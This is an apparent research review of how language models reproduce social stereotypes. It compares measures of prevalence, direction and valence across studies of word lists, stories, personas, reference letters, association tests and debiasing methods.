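More recent work suggests that the method alone can greatly change the result. *Redirected, Not Removed*, a 2026 comparison of stereotyping across seven tasks, gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a stereotype score of about 0.15 when it continues a passage and 0.91 when it makes a decision. Two models tested in different ways could therefore easily produce different results even if they had learned similar stereotypes. A researcher could separate the effect of the method from differences between the models by applying both methods to one model with public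 weights.

The wording of the question seems to matter less for the main result, since the blunter prompt that didn't mention "most Americans" led to the same conclusions.

### Evidence from other models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full test on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is the taxonomy study by the same researchers, Nicolas and Caliskan, who used the same categories and the same request for 50 characteristics, and added two models with public weights, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B. They again found that ChatGPT described women more in terms of Sociability and men more in terms of Assertiveness, although the direction scores were similar. The ChatGPT model was again GPT-3.5, so this result repeats the earlier finding in greater detail but doesn't extend it to another model.

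The study compares the two added models' averages over all the categories with those from people. The models closely matched people in how much they wrote about each dimension, with correlations of 0.96 for Mixtral and 0.94 for both Llama 3 and ChatGPT. The correlations for direction were much lower, between 0.56 and 0.60. This looks like strong evidence that models reproduce what people talk about more faithfully than how favourably people talk about it.

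Most of the gap, however, comes from one dimension, Deviance. People's words about it were mostly at the low end, such as "normal" (an average direction of −0.52), while the models' words were mostly at the high end, such as "unique" (0.37 to 0.59). Without Deviance, the correlations for direction rise to between 0.85 and 0.93, nearly as high as those for prevalence. These figures are averages over all the groups, so they can't show whether a model reproduces the differences between, say, nurses and doctors.

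Nicolas and Caliskan added ChatGPT 4.5 in their 2025 follow-up, which studied the dimensions that appear in the models' stereotypes. The follow-up does not establish whether the pairs of groups that GPT-3.5 rates alike but describes differently are the same for ChatGPT 4.5.

Newer models still describe groups in stereotyped ways. *StereoTales* (2026) found stereotypes in stories that 23 recent models wrote; for example, twelve of the models associated Jewish characters with jobs in finance. Such an association shows that a model links a trait with a group, but it doesn't separate how favourable the model's words about the group are from how many of those words concern a given dimension. The surname result in ChatGPT would be a good one to replicate first, because the test needs only a list of names and the same request for 50 words, and a gap of 12 percentage points in Competence would be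 easy to see.

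## What models' descriptions are about, from word lists to stories

In their taxonomy study, Nicolas and Caliskan report that when models list the characteristics of social groups, only about 54% of the words from GPT-3.5 and Mixtral concern Warmth or Competence, compared with 63% from Llama 3. An audit limited to these two dimensions would therefore miss more than a third of Llama 3's words and nearly half of those from the other two models. The full set of dimensions covers 93.5% of the words from GPT-3.5, 94.3% from Llama 3 and 88.4% from Mixtral. The rest are mostly names and one-off answers.

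### All fourteen dimensions

The table gives the average prevalence of each dimension across all categories. The figures for people come from the third study by Nicolas and colleagues and its replication, which together had 797 participants.

| Dimension | People | ChatGPT | Mixtral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 17.7% | 20.9% | 17.7% | 16.8% |
| Morality | 15.8% | 17.0% | 17.3% | 24.7% |
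| Sociability | 15.7% | 12.5% | 12.3% | 17.6% |
| Assertiveness | 14.2% | 19.9% | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| Status | 9.4% | 9.4% | 9.3% | 6.0% |
| Appearance | 8.0% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Emotion | 7.6% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| Beliefs | 6.9% | 10.2% | 8.0% | 6.6% |
| Deviance | 3.8% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Health | 3.3% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Occupation | 2.3% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 1.5% |
| Social groups | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
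| Geography | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Other (family, culture, arts and so on) | 2.2% | 3.4% | 4.3% | 2.8% |

Dictionaries written for human stereotypes can't reveal subjects that only models bring up. To look for such subjects, Nicolas and Caliskan computed an embedding for each of the 5,871 different answers in their ChatGPT data and grouped the answers into clusters of similar meaning. The dictionaries already covered nearly all of the clusters' themes, which included wealth, religion, nationality and bad moods. Two clusters grouped words by spelling (one gathered words beginning with "un"), and nine had mixed themes.

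So the models' descriptions don't seem to have a major subject that is unique to them, but the analysis doesn't establish that there are exactly fourteen dimensions. The researchers tried every number of clusters from 2 to 60. Fit was best with 2 clusters on six measures and with 59 on five, and the researchers chose 59 because it preserved more detail.

In their 2025 follow-up, Nicolas and Caliskan prompted four models, including ChatGPT 4.5, for personal stereotypes as well as for what most Americans think. Much the same dimensions emerged from both prompts and all four models, so the list of subjects is not specific to GPT-3.5.

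The descriptions differed greatly between groups, which the averages don't show. ChatGPT used more Sociability words for women and more Assertiveness words for men. It described gay people largely by their membership of social groups. It described heterosexual people more in terms of Deviance, with words such as "average" and "normal", which are at the low end of that dimension. Emotion words were common in its descriptions of poor people.

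The word "normal" is roughly neutral, so a measure of valence would hardly register it. But if a model calls heterosexual people normal and rarely uses the word for gay people, it treats one group as the standard and the other as the exception. The result for gay people is harder to interpret, because some words about social groups may only restate the category.

### Why models match people on subject matter but not on valence

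The models match people more closely on prevalence than on direction, and least closely on valence. Nicolas and Caliskan's correlations use the dimensions as data points.

| | ChatGPT | Mixtral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people, prevalence | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Correlation with people, direction | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with people, valence | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
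| Average valence of the model's words | 0.19 | 0.26 | −0.03 |

Only part of the evidence fits the explanation that safety training led the chatbots to describe every group favourably without changing what the descriptions were about. ChatGPT and Mixtral had been through chatbot training, and their words were favourable on average. The Llama 3 model was a base model, trained to continue text but not to act as a chatbot, and its words were neutral on average, much like people's.

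Words about Health also fit the explanation. Both people and ChatGPT wrote more about illness than about fitness, with an average direction of −0.75 for people and −0.40 for ChatGPT. But the average valence of these words was −0.31 for people and 0.18 for ChatGPT, so ChatGPT wrote about illness in much less unpleasant terms.

However, general niceness can't explain the low correlations for valence, because adding 0.2 to the valence of every dimension would leave the correlation with people unchanged. To lower the correlation, training would have to raise some dimensions more than others. In that case the base model, which never had the training, should match people best, but it has the lowest correlation of the three.

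People's descriptions may not have much of a valence pattern for models to match. Of the 14 dimensions, 13 have an average valence between −0.08 and 0.14. Small errors in the valence scores can change the order of values this close together. Prevalence varies far more, from 1.5% for Geography to 17.7% for Ability, so its order is easier to recover.

Fourteen data points also leave a lot of uncertainty. If the dimensions were independent observations, the 95% range would be about −0.34 to 0.68 for ChatGPT's valence correlation and 0.82 to 0.98 for its prevalence correlation. These ranges support the conclusion that ChatGPT matches people better on prevalence than on valence, but its match on valence could be moderate or nonexistent. The direction correlations rest on only eight dimensions, and Deviance causes most of the shortfall there.

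The high correlation for prevalence should also be treated with some caution, because part of it comes from the gap between the four facets of Warmth and Competence, which are common everywhere, and the ten rarer dimensions. Without the four facets, the published averages still give correlations between 0.84 and 0.90, so the models reproduce more than that gap. But both sets of words were coded with the same dictionaries, and a list as long as the one for Morality will match many words in almost any description.

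The models also differed in what they wrote about. Morality makes up 24.7% of Llama 3's words and 17% of ChatGPT's. One possible reason is that safety training discourages insults, which are more common on some subjects than on others. If training stops a chatbot from calling groups "greedy" or "dishonest", and the chatbot doesn't use kinder Morality words instead, Morality will make up a smaller share of its words.

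These two models differ in too many other ways to test that idea. A better test would compare the base and chatbot versions of one model. Nicolas and Caliskan used both versions of Llama 3, but they took the word lists from the base version and used the chatbot version only for ratings, which the base version mostly failed to provide.

### From words to sentences

Prevalence is easy to count in a list of single words, but a sentence of prose can touch on a dimension without containing any word from that dimension's dictionary. *How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2024) uses embeddings to address this problem and compares five sources of stereotypes about ten occupations, including nurses, farmers, bankers and politicians.

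Two of the sources, rating scales and lists of adjectives, came from the first study by Nicolas and colleagues. The third was StereoSet, a collection of stereotypical sentences that American crowdworkers wrote on request. The fourth was GPT-3.5, which supplied about 81 sentences per occupation when asked about adjectives, stereotypes and beliefs. The last was Twitter, where Fraser and colleagues began with about 119,000 tweets per occupation and kept about 2,800, mainly those from North America in the form "nurses are" plus an adjective.

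They first replaced the name of the occupation with "these people", so that "nurses are smart" and "scientists are smart" would get the same score. They then scored each sentence from −1 to 1 on each of six dimensions, depending on whether its embedding was closer to sentences such as "These people are always friendly" or to their opposites. A sentence counted as about a dimension if its score was 0.5 or higher, or −0.5 or lower. They chose this cutoff because it roughly separated words already known to belong to a dimension from words known to belong to other dimensions.

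The cut-off is a sensible way to get prevalence from a measure of direction, but it mixes prevalence with strength because it excludes mildly worded sentences as well as irrelevant ones. A model that calls nurses "quite pleasant" in every sentence could therefore appear never to mention their warmth. Dictionary coding would count "pleasant" even when the praise is faint.

Across all ten occupations, Ability and Morality came up often and Beliefs rarely. Morality was much more common in texts about politicians, and Status in texts about chief executives, bankers and lawyers. Ability was the most common dimension for scientists, engineers and accountants, and tied with Sociability for teachers.

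Two methods can give different results for a dimension with the same name, as they did for farmers' assertiveness. On the rating scales, farmers were the least assertive of the ten occupations, but they came second highest when Fraser and colleagues scored the adjectives that the same participants had written. Participants seem to have taken "assertive" to mean pushy, whereas "hard-working" and "strong" also raised the score for the adjectives. Participants also rated farmers as the most traditional and conservative of the ten, but few of the texts mentioned this.

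Some stereotypes appeared in only some of the sources. StereoSet and the tweets both contained the claim that bankers are Jewish. GPT-3.5's answers did not, even though one of the questions asked directly for common stereotypes. Fraser and colleagues conclude that neither ChatGPT nor the rating scales clearly convey the most offensive stereotypes. An auditor who only asks a chatbot what the stereotypes are may get a list that leaves out the most offensive ones.

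### What 23 models put in their stories

The link between Jewish people and finance does appear when recent models write fiction. *StereoTales* examined more than 650,000 stories in ten languages, written by 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each prompt gave one fact about the main character, such as a low income or a religion, and one situation, such as a job interview, and the model had to invent the rest. Each model wrote one story of about 200 words for every combination of 79 facts and 36 situations, which made 2,844 stories per language. Three other language models then read each story and recorded 19 attributes of the character, including religion, education and profession.

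To decide whether two attributes go together unusually often, the researchers calculated the lift:

**lift = share of characters with the second attribute, among those with the first ÷ share of all characters with the second attribute**

If 10% of all characters work in finance, and 24% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 2.4. The researchers called an association over-represented if its lift was at least 2 and it passed a significance test corrected for the large number of pairs tested. This left 1,580 associations.

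Lift is closely related to diagnosticity, and it too can be high for something rare. The researchers' online summary of *StereoTales* gives a lift of 8.8 for Jewish characters in stories where the prompt specifies a job in business, finance or law. If 1% of all characters were Jewish, a lift of 8.8 would mean that only 8.8% of the characters in these jobs were Jewish.

Common attributes have the opposite problem. According to the same summary, about 60% of the characters in GPT-5.4's stories are women. If every secretary in those stories were a woman, the lift would be 100 ÷ 60, or about 1.7, which is below the cut-off of 2. The cut-off therefore makes some gender stereotypes impossible to detect in models that write mostly about one sex.

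The researchers asked 247 people in the UK which associations are harmful. Participants read plain statements of the associations, for example that characters with a low income more often had only a basic education. They rated from 1 to 5 whether each one reinforces a harmful stereotype, and separately judged whether the pattern is common in real life. About eight people rated each association, and it counted as harmful if the median rating was 4 or more.

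By this standard, about 15% of the associations were harmful. Every model produced some, from 20 in MiniMax M2.5 to 45 in Gemini 3 Flash, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. All 23 models tended to give non-binary characters jobs in the arts, and ten tended to make high-income characters Jewish. Most people consider wealth desirable and have no objection to work in the arts, so the harm ratings measure something other than how favourable a trait is.

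The panel probably missed some harmful associations. Nine in ten of the raters were White and all lived in the UK, so they may not have recognised stereotypes from elsewhere. This matters because about half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in at most two of the ten languages.

*StereoTales* records facts about a character, such as a job or a disability, but not whether the character is kind or clever, so it doesn't measure the prevalence of Warmth or Competence. Its attributes overlap with Occupation, Status, Health and Social Groups, which are among the dimensions that audits of Warmth and Competence leave out.

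### Reference letters

Reference letters are nearly all praise, so they are a good place to look for favourable text with unequal content. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, asked ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early model with public weights, to write letters from short biographies. They made a male and a female version of each biography by swapping names and gendered words. After removing failed attempts, they had 6,028 letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca.

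A classifier then labelled sentences as agentic (about leading, achieving or speaking up) or communal (about helping and getting on with people), which roughly correspond to Assertiveness and Warmth. The measure was the share of agentic sentences in each letter, a form of prevalence with the sentence as the unit. Both models wrote a larger share of agentic sentences for men.

The Alpaca letters are a better example of equal praise than the ChatGPT letters, which were also more positive about men. The Alpaca letters' difference in positivity was not significant at the 5% level (p = .07), but their difference in agentic language was far too large to be chance.

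With thousands of letters, however, even a small difference can be highly statistically significant. If half of the letters were for men, the published statistics imply a gap in agentic language of just over a quarter of a standard deviation for both models. A reader could not detect a gap that small in one letter, though it could add up over many applicants. The classifier also learned the distinction from examples that ChatGPT wrote, so what it labels as agentic may depend on how ChatGPT writes agentic text.

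Wan and colleagues also examined sentences that the biographies didn't support. In both ChatGPT's and Alpaca's letters for women, these invented sentences were less agentic than the letters as a whole. This suggests that stereotypes enter most easily where the model has to make something up.

More recent results are mixed. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) also measured the share of agentic sentences, in essays that a model wrote from biographies of men and women. When the prompt contained no gendered cues, the share averaged 0.610 for men and 0.591 for women, a difference that could easily be chance with 400 essays per group. A clear gap appeared only when the prompt was deliberately biased. The average for women then fell to 0.288, and the average for men rose slightly, to 0.631.

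*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) counted agentic and communal words in German résumés written by several families of models, and found no broad difference between men and women. The résumés were of similar length, so the shares of these words did not differ broadly either. But a résumé consists mostly of jobs and qualifications, so it gives a model less room than a reference letter does to call someone a joy to work with.

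### Personas

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 2,700 personas, or descriptions of imaginary people, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The descriptions were very positive, with an average sentiment of 0.93 for GPT-3.5 and 0.83 for GPT-4 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The researchers then looked for words that were significantly more common in personas of one group than in personas of a group that American culture treats as the default. The default groups were White people for race and men for gender. For example, a word counted as distinctive of Asian women only if it was more common in their personas than in both the personas of White people and the personas of men.

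None of the main distinguishing words had a negative sentiment score, but together they formed familiar stereotypes. The personas described Asian women as "petite" and "delicate" and Latina women as "vibrant" and "curvy". Words about heritage and culture set several minority groups apart from White people. "Resilient" and "resilience" appeared mainly in personas of Black women and other women of colour. Cheng and colleagues cite research linking the ideal of the strong Black woman to psychological distress, partly because it treats hardship as something to endure rather than to change.

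This method compares individual words, as Gans and colleagues' analysis of listed traits does, so it can detect differences within a dimension. The personas of White people also included many words about looks, such as "blonde" and "freckles", but those words present White people as ordinary, while the words for Asian women present them as exotic.

A fixed list of stereotypes was a worse measure. Cheng and colleagues counted words from a published list of stereotypes about Black people and found that GPT-3.5 used more of them for White personas than for Black ones. The model avoided the list's insults for everyone, and it described both White and Black personas as "tall" and "athletic".

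Companies and researchers now use personas to stand in for real people. According to Penn State, researchers led by Shomir Wilson found that chatbots playing people from some demographic groups still relied on superficial stereotypes and exaggerated cultural markers. They presented the work in January 2026.

### Whether word lists predict ordinary use

These studies count different things, so their results can't be pooled.

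| Study | Kind of text | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolas and Caliskan | Lists of single words | Share of words on each dimension |
| Fraser and colleagues | Sentences | Share of sentences with a strong score on a dimension |
| Wan and colleagues | Reference letters | Share of sentences that are agentic |
| Cheng and colleagues | Personas and stories | Words that are more common for one group than for the default group |
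| *StereoTales* | Stories | Attributes at least twice as common for one kind of character |

The analyses of word lists, scored sentences and reference letters measure prevalence as a share of the text. The persona methods and *StereoTales* instead measure how distinctive a trait is of a group.

People usually ask chatbots for letters, stories and advice, and few ask for 50 adjectives about nurses. The word-list prompt is also about what most Americans think, so a model could report a stereotype without using it, as a sociologist does.

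There is some evidence that the associations in models' word lists also appear in their longer writing. In Nicolas and Caliskan's 2025 study, the lists predicted what the models wrote in stories about the same groups. Cheng and colleagues found similar patterns in personas and in short stories, where "martial arts" was distinctive of Asian characters and "determined" of several minority groups. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) likewise found stereotypes in models' answers to survey questions and in the text they generated.

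The gender results are less consistent. GPT-3.5's word lists and ChatGPT's reference letters both had more about leadership or assertiveness for men, but the essays and résumés from 2026 were nearly equal for men and women. Newer models may be less biased in this respect, or the later tasks may have left the model less to invent. A model given only "a woman" has to make up the whole person, while one given a biography already has most of the content. The studies differ in model, task and language, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

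An auditor could check whether word lists can stand in for reference letters by asking one current model for both about the same groups, then coding both by dimension. If a group with 12 percentage points fewer Competence words in its lists also had noticeably less about competence in its letters, the lists would be a fair substitute for the letters, which take more work to test. The auditor should repeat the test with full biographies in the prompts, because that is closer to how people ask for letters.

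## What tests and corrections based on valence leave out

Most tests of bias in language models measure how close a group's name is to pleasant words, how favourable a piece of text is, or which of two sentences a model prefers. They don't produce a list of traits that a researcher could sort by dimension. Whether one of these tests can detect a difference in prevalence depends on what the researcher compares.

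The table shows the results of seven tests on Groups A and B from the worked example. The two groups match in direction and overall valence but differ in the prevalence of Warmth and Competence. We assume that the model's preferences follow the counts in its 50-word lists, that a group's embedding is the average of the embeddings of those words, and that two words are either close or not. Real models don't fit these assumptions exactly, so the figures only show what each test could detect in principle.

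| Test | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to pleasant words minus closeness to unpleasant words | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Closeness to Warmth words minus closeness to Competence words | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Average sentiment or regard of the descriptions | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| How often the model prefers "kind" to "cruel" | 80% | 80% |
| How often the model prefers "kind" to "brilliant" | 75% | 25% |
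| Position on an axis from cold to warm | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| How often the model picks this group as the warmer of the two | 50% | 50% |

### Association tests

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to infer people's biases from their reaction times. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted it to word embeddings, with closeness in place of speed. In the best-known version, each word for a group gets this score:

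**association = average closeness to pleasant words − average closeness to unpleasant words**

The researcher compares the scores of two groups and checks whether a gap that large would be likely by chance. The model describes groups A and B with 32 compliments and 8 insults each, so they get the same score, whatever the compliments are about.

The same formula works with any two sets of words, and researchers have used it to study associations with topics from the start. For example, Caliskan and colleagues compared closeness to words about family and careers. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes another of their results, in which male words such as "brother" and "grandfather" were closer to science words than female words were. A test of this kind would easily distinguish Group A from Group B.

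Whether a study finds bias can depend on the words it tests. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports no clear difference between male and female names in how close they were to positive and negative emotion words. The study also tested how strongly academic subjects and occupations were associated with each sex, which the emotion words could not have revealed.

Even a test of subject matter only compares two subjects with each other, so it doesn't measure prevalence. A group with 20 Warmth words and 20 Competence words would score zero, and so would a group with 5 of each. The researcher also has to pick the subjects in advance, so a test of family against careers can't detect that a model repeatedly mentions one group's health.

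### Sentiment and regard scores

Researchers often score generated text with a classifier that rates each sentence from negative to positive. Sentiment scores measure the tone of the sentence, while regard scores measure how it makes the person or group look. "He was delighted with his new career as a burglar" has a cheerful tone but doesn't reflect well on him. Regard is therefore the better measure of bias, but it still measures favourability.

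Neither score distinguishes Group A from Group B. A sentiment score would also have missed the stereotypes in the very positive personas that Cheng and colleagues studied.

### Choosing between two sentences

StereoSet is a benchmark as well as the collection of crowdworkers' sentences that Fraser and colleagues used as a source of stereotypes. Each item has a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated version. The main score is the share of items for which the model gives the stereotypical version a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one, and the ideal score is 50%.

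Whether such an item can detect prevalence depends on which word its author chose as the opposite of the stereotype. If the options are "kind" and "cruel", the model picks "kind" 80% of the time for both groups, because four fifths of the Warmth words in each list are favourable. If the options are "kind" and "brilliant", it picks "kind" 75% of the time for Group A and 25% for Group B.

*Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* raises the question of whether an anti-stereotype must be the literal opposite of a stereotype or can be anything else. One of its examples is the cold-hearted career woman as the anti-stereotype of the nurturing housewife. The two differ both in the direction of Warmth and in subject, which shifts from home to work. If a model prefers the housewife, a researcher can't tell which difference was responsible.

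Another benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, keeps the sentence the same and changes the group, which makes it better at detecting prevalence. If a model is more likely to call people kind when they belong to Group A, it will tend to rate "people in Group A are kind" as more likely than the same sentence about Group B, even if the model describes both groups' Warmth equally favourably. But the benchmark combines all its items into one percentage, which doesn't show whether the stereotypes differ in subject or in favourability.

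Like rating scales, both benchmarks use traits that somebody else has chosen, so neither shows which traits a model would bring up itself.

### Positions between cold and warm

Projection methods place each group on an axis between two opposites. In *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024) did this for twelve models with public weights, including several versions of Llama 3 and Gemma. For each dimension, they separately averaged the embeddings of words at the high and low ends, then subtracted one average from the other to get an axis. They then placed 100 female and 100 male names on each axis.

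All twelve models had statistically significant gender differences. Female names generally scored higher on Warmth and male names on Competence. The two exceptions were GPT-Neo, a very small model in which female names scored higher on both, and OLMo, which had no significant difference in Competence. On the narrower dimensions, female names scored higher on Morality in 11 models and on Sociability in 10, while male names scored higher on Ability in 9. Words such as "woman" and "brother" gave weaker results, partly because there were only nine such words for each sex.

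These scores are meant to measure direction, but they can also reflect prevalence. Words unrelated to Warmth move a group's score towards the middle of the axis, and a projection can't exclude them as dictionary coding does. Group B has more of these words, so a researcher would conclude that the model describes Group A as warmer, when it only describes Group A's warmth more often.

Schuster and colleagues' finding that female names are warmer than male names could mean that the models associate women with kinder traits, with more traits about kindness, or both. To separate the two, a researcher could add each name's closeness to warm words and its closeness to cold words, instead of subtracting one from the other. The sum is a rough measure of prevalence, similar to the one Nicolas and colleagues used in 2022.

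The researchers checked their axes by predicting whether other dictionary words were at the high or low end. Accuracy for Warmth ranged from 66% to 83%. This is a reasonable check on direction, but it doesn't test whether the axis separates words about Warmth from words about other things.

### Asking a model which group is warmer

Wu, Li and Xue (2026), in *SCoUT*, measured direction by asking models to compare groups. They took 98 groups, such as doctors, criminals and poor White people, and asked which of two was warmer or more competent. They repeated each question ten times and in both orders. They then gave every group a hidden score, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often the model picks one group over the other:

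**chance of picking the first group = Φ((first score − second score) ÷ combined noise)**

Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Two groups with equal scores each have a 50% chance. The scores correctly predicted 69% to 98% of the comparisons the researchers had held back, with the best results from models of about 70 billion parameters.

The comparisons distinguished between groups more finely than direct ratings, which gave more than a third of the groups the same warmth score. When the prompt encouraged reasoning, the models also ranked the groups in much the same order, with average correlations of 0.92 for warmth and 0.97 for competence.

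None of this measures prevalence, because the question brings up warmth even if the model would not have. If the model answers according to direction, it should not favour Group A over Group B. It might still choose Group A because warmth is more strongly associated with that group, and the score would then mix direction and prevalence, as projections do. Wu and colleagues could check this by comparing their scores with freely generated word lists for the same groups.

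They also looked for the scores inside Llama 3.3 70B, in its attention heads, which are components that combine information from different parts of a text. From the activity of single heads, the researchers could predict the ranking of groups with a correlation of up to 0.83 for warmth and 0.90 for competence. They then raised or lowered the activity of the most informative heads while the model wrote reviews of professors.

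A classifier scored how communal the reviews were, meaning how much they concerned helping and getting on with people. The average score was 57.5 without the intervention, 86.7 when the researchers increased warmth and 40.4 when they decreased it. However, reviews of Hispanic men became more communal in both cases.

The communal score that Wu and colleagues treat as a proxy for warmth may be closer to a measure of prevalence. A review's score could rise because the review describes the professor as kinder, or because it has more sentences about kindness and fewer about research. If the second explanation is right, adjusting a model's "warmth" can change what its descriptions are about. Coding the reviews for both direction and prevalence would show which changed.

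### Prevalence under another name

In the 2025 study *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, 97 people and three older models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 2) rated seven groups on traits such as "friendly" and "capable". They also listed five keywords for each group, and the researchers counted how many concerned Warmth or Competence.

People rated nonbinary people low on both Warmth and Competence. They also used fewer Warmth and Competence keywords for all four minority groups (gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and nonbinary people) than for women, men or heterosexual people. GPT-3.5's keywords followed a similar pattern.

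A small share of Warmth words means that warmth has low prevalence in the descriptions of a group. This is different from the group being seen as cold, although the study presents the keyword counts as further evidence of negative stereotypes. GPT-3.5's most frequent keywords for bisexual people were "fluid", "diverse", "inclusive", "open-minded" and "misunderstood". None of these means unkind or incompetent, and several are about being different. The keywords therefore show that the descriptions are more about identity and less about character or skill, which the ratings don't capture.

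The counts are also an imperfect measure of prevalence. The dictionaries contained only 45% of the distinct keywords. The researchers coded the rest by how similar they were to a list of favourable words such as "kind" and "competent", so they may have missed some unfavourable words about the same dimensions.

### Removing an axis from embeddings

Several methods for reducing bias (debiasing) work on the same axes as the tests. Older methods needed a separate set of word pairs for each kind of bias, such as "man" and "woman" for gender. In *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model*, Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) instead used pairs such as "sociable" and "unsociable", or "able" and "unable", so one correction could cover gender, race and age. They found the axes for Warmth and Competence by subtracting the low word's embedding from the high word's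 in each pair, then removed those axes from every word's embedding.

A simplified embedding shows why this could leave prevalence unchanged. Each word has two numbers, one for its Warmth direction and one for whether it concerns Warmth at all. "Friendly" is (1, 1), "unfriendly" is (−1, 1) and "tall" is (0, 0). Subtracting "unfriendly" from "friendly" gives the axis (2, 0), which contains only direction because both words concern Warmth and their second numbers cancel.

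| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | (0.36, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| Group B | (0.12, 0.2) | (0, 0.2) |

After the correction, both groups are halfway between friendly and unfriendly, but Warmth is still three times as prevalent for Group A. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and don't separate the two properties so neatly, so the effect on prevalence needs testing.

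Omrani and colleagues also tested their method by ranking professions twice, for example by closeness to male words and then by closeness to female words, and checking whether the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match perfectly.

| | No correction | Warmth and Competence pairs | Pairs made for that bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Race | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
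| Age | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

These results are for partial projection, which removes a different amount of the axis from each word. Removing the axis completely had far less effect, with correlations of 0.83, 0.74 and 0.34. According to the published formula, partial projection also adds the same vector to every word, which makes all words more alike, so some of the improvement may have little to do with Warmth or Competence. The correction also lowered the embeddings' score on a standard analogy test from 0.39 to 0.29.

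The profession test does involve subject matter, since it would detect that women are closer to "nurse" and men to "engineer", but it doesn't show whether one group is still closer to words about Warmth in general.

### Retraining a model

Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*, retrained BERT, an early language model, instead of editing fixed embeddings. Their training penalised the model when a person's name was close to words such as "warm", "cold", "competent" or "incompetent". A second penalty, with four times the weight, kept the embeddings near their original values so that the model would still work.

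An association test measured bias using names in many different sentences. A positive score means the favourable words were closer to the first group's names.

| Groups compared | Words | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black Americans | Warm or cold | 0.77 | −0.12 |
| White and Black Americans | Competent or incompetent | 0.67 | −0.18 |
| White and Black Americans | Pleasant or unpleasant | 0.47 | 0.16 |
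| White men and Mexican American women | Warm or cold | 0.43 | −0.03 |
| White men and Mexican American women | Competent or incompetent | 0.51 | −0.04 |
| White men and Mexican American women | Pleasant or unpleasant | 0.17 | 0.13 |

After the correction, the remaining differences on Warmth and Competence were not significant, and the model did about as well as before on most of the language tasks tested. Before the correction, the test using pleasant and unpleasant words gave the smallest score for both pairs of groups. A test of general valence would have made BERT look much less biased against Mexican American women than the other two tests did.

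This method might also reduce differences in prevalence, because it penalises closeness to each word separately. In the simplified embedding, a group at (x, y) has a closeness of x + y to "friendly" and −x + y to "unfriendly". Their squares add up to 2x² + 2y², so training to reduce the total shrinks both x (direction) and y (prevalence). Ungless and colleagues can't tell whether this happened, because their test subtracts closeness to cold words from closeness to warm ones, which cancels out y. They also warn that tests on embeddings often correlate poorly with bias in actual applications.

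Other corrections train a model on anti-stereotypes. Suppose a model describes Group A with 50 words, of which 24 are kind and 6 are unkind. Training it on literal opposites of the stereotypes might change those counts to 15 each. Direction would fall from 0.6 to 0, but 30 of the 50 words would still be about Warmth. To change that, the training examples would have to be about something else, such as the group's skills.

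Nicolas and Caliskan say that corrections aimed at direction may indirectly reduce differences in prevalence, but that developers should test for this rather than assume it. Their study doesn't include such a test.

### What post-training reduces

Chatbot developers also reduce bias through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's largest published study of the subject, tested whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names. The researchers generated replies to real requests for users with different names, then had GPT-4o judge pairs of replies without being told which name had received which.

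The judge decided whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Because replies vary by chance, the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes:

**net rate = pairs that fit the stereotype − pairs that reverse it**

If ChatGPT suggested nursing or medicine to everyone at random, the two rates would cancel out.

In a random sample of chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model tested. It was highest for open-ended writing, and exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. The researchers also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for replies that meet their criteria. Across 19 kinds of request, the rates fell to about a fifth of their earlier level.

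This definition of a stereotype doesn't depend on valence. Advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor counts as harmful even though both are respected jobs, so the test can detect some differences in subject matter. GPT-4o's judgements about gender also correlated well with people's (0.86), though the correlation was much weaker for stereotypes about Hispanic people (0.34).

Eloundou and colleagues studied how a chatbot treats its users, which may differ from how it describes groups. Their judge compares one pair of replies at a time. If a model mentions competence in 43% of its words about one group and 31% about another, every pair may still look harmless. Their second method can find such patterns by looking for features that are more common in replies to one group across thousands of chats. In stories, GPT-4o picked the reply to the female name as the one with more emotion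 in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. They treat these results as a proof of concept, because GPT-4o's labels for such features matched people's less closely.

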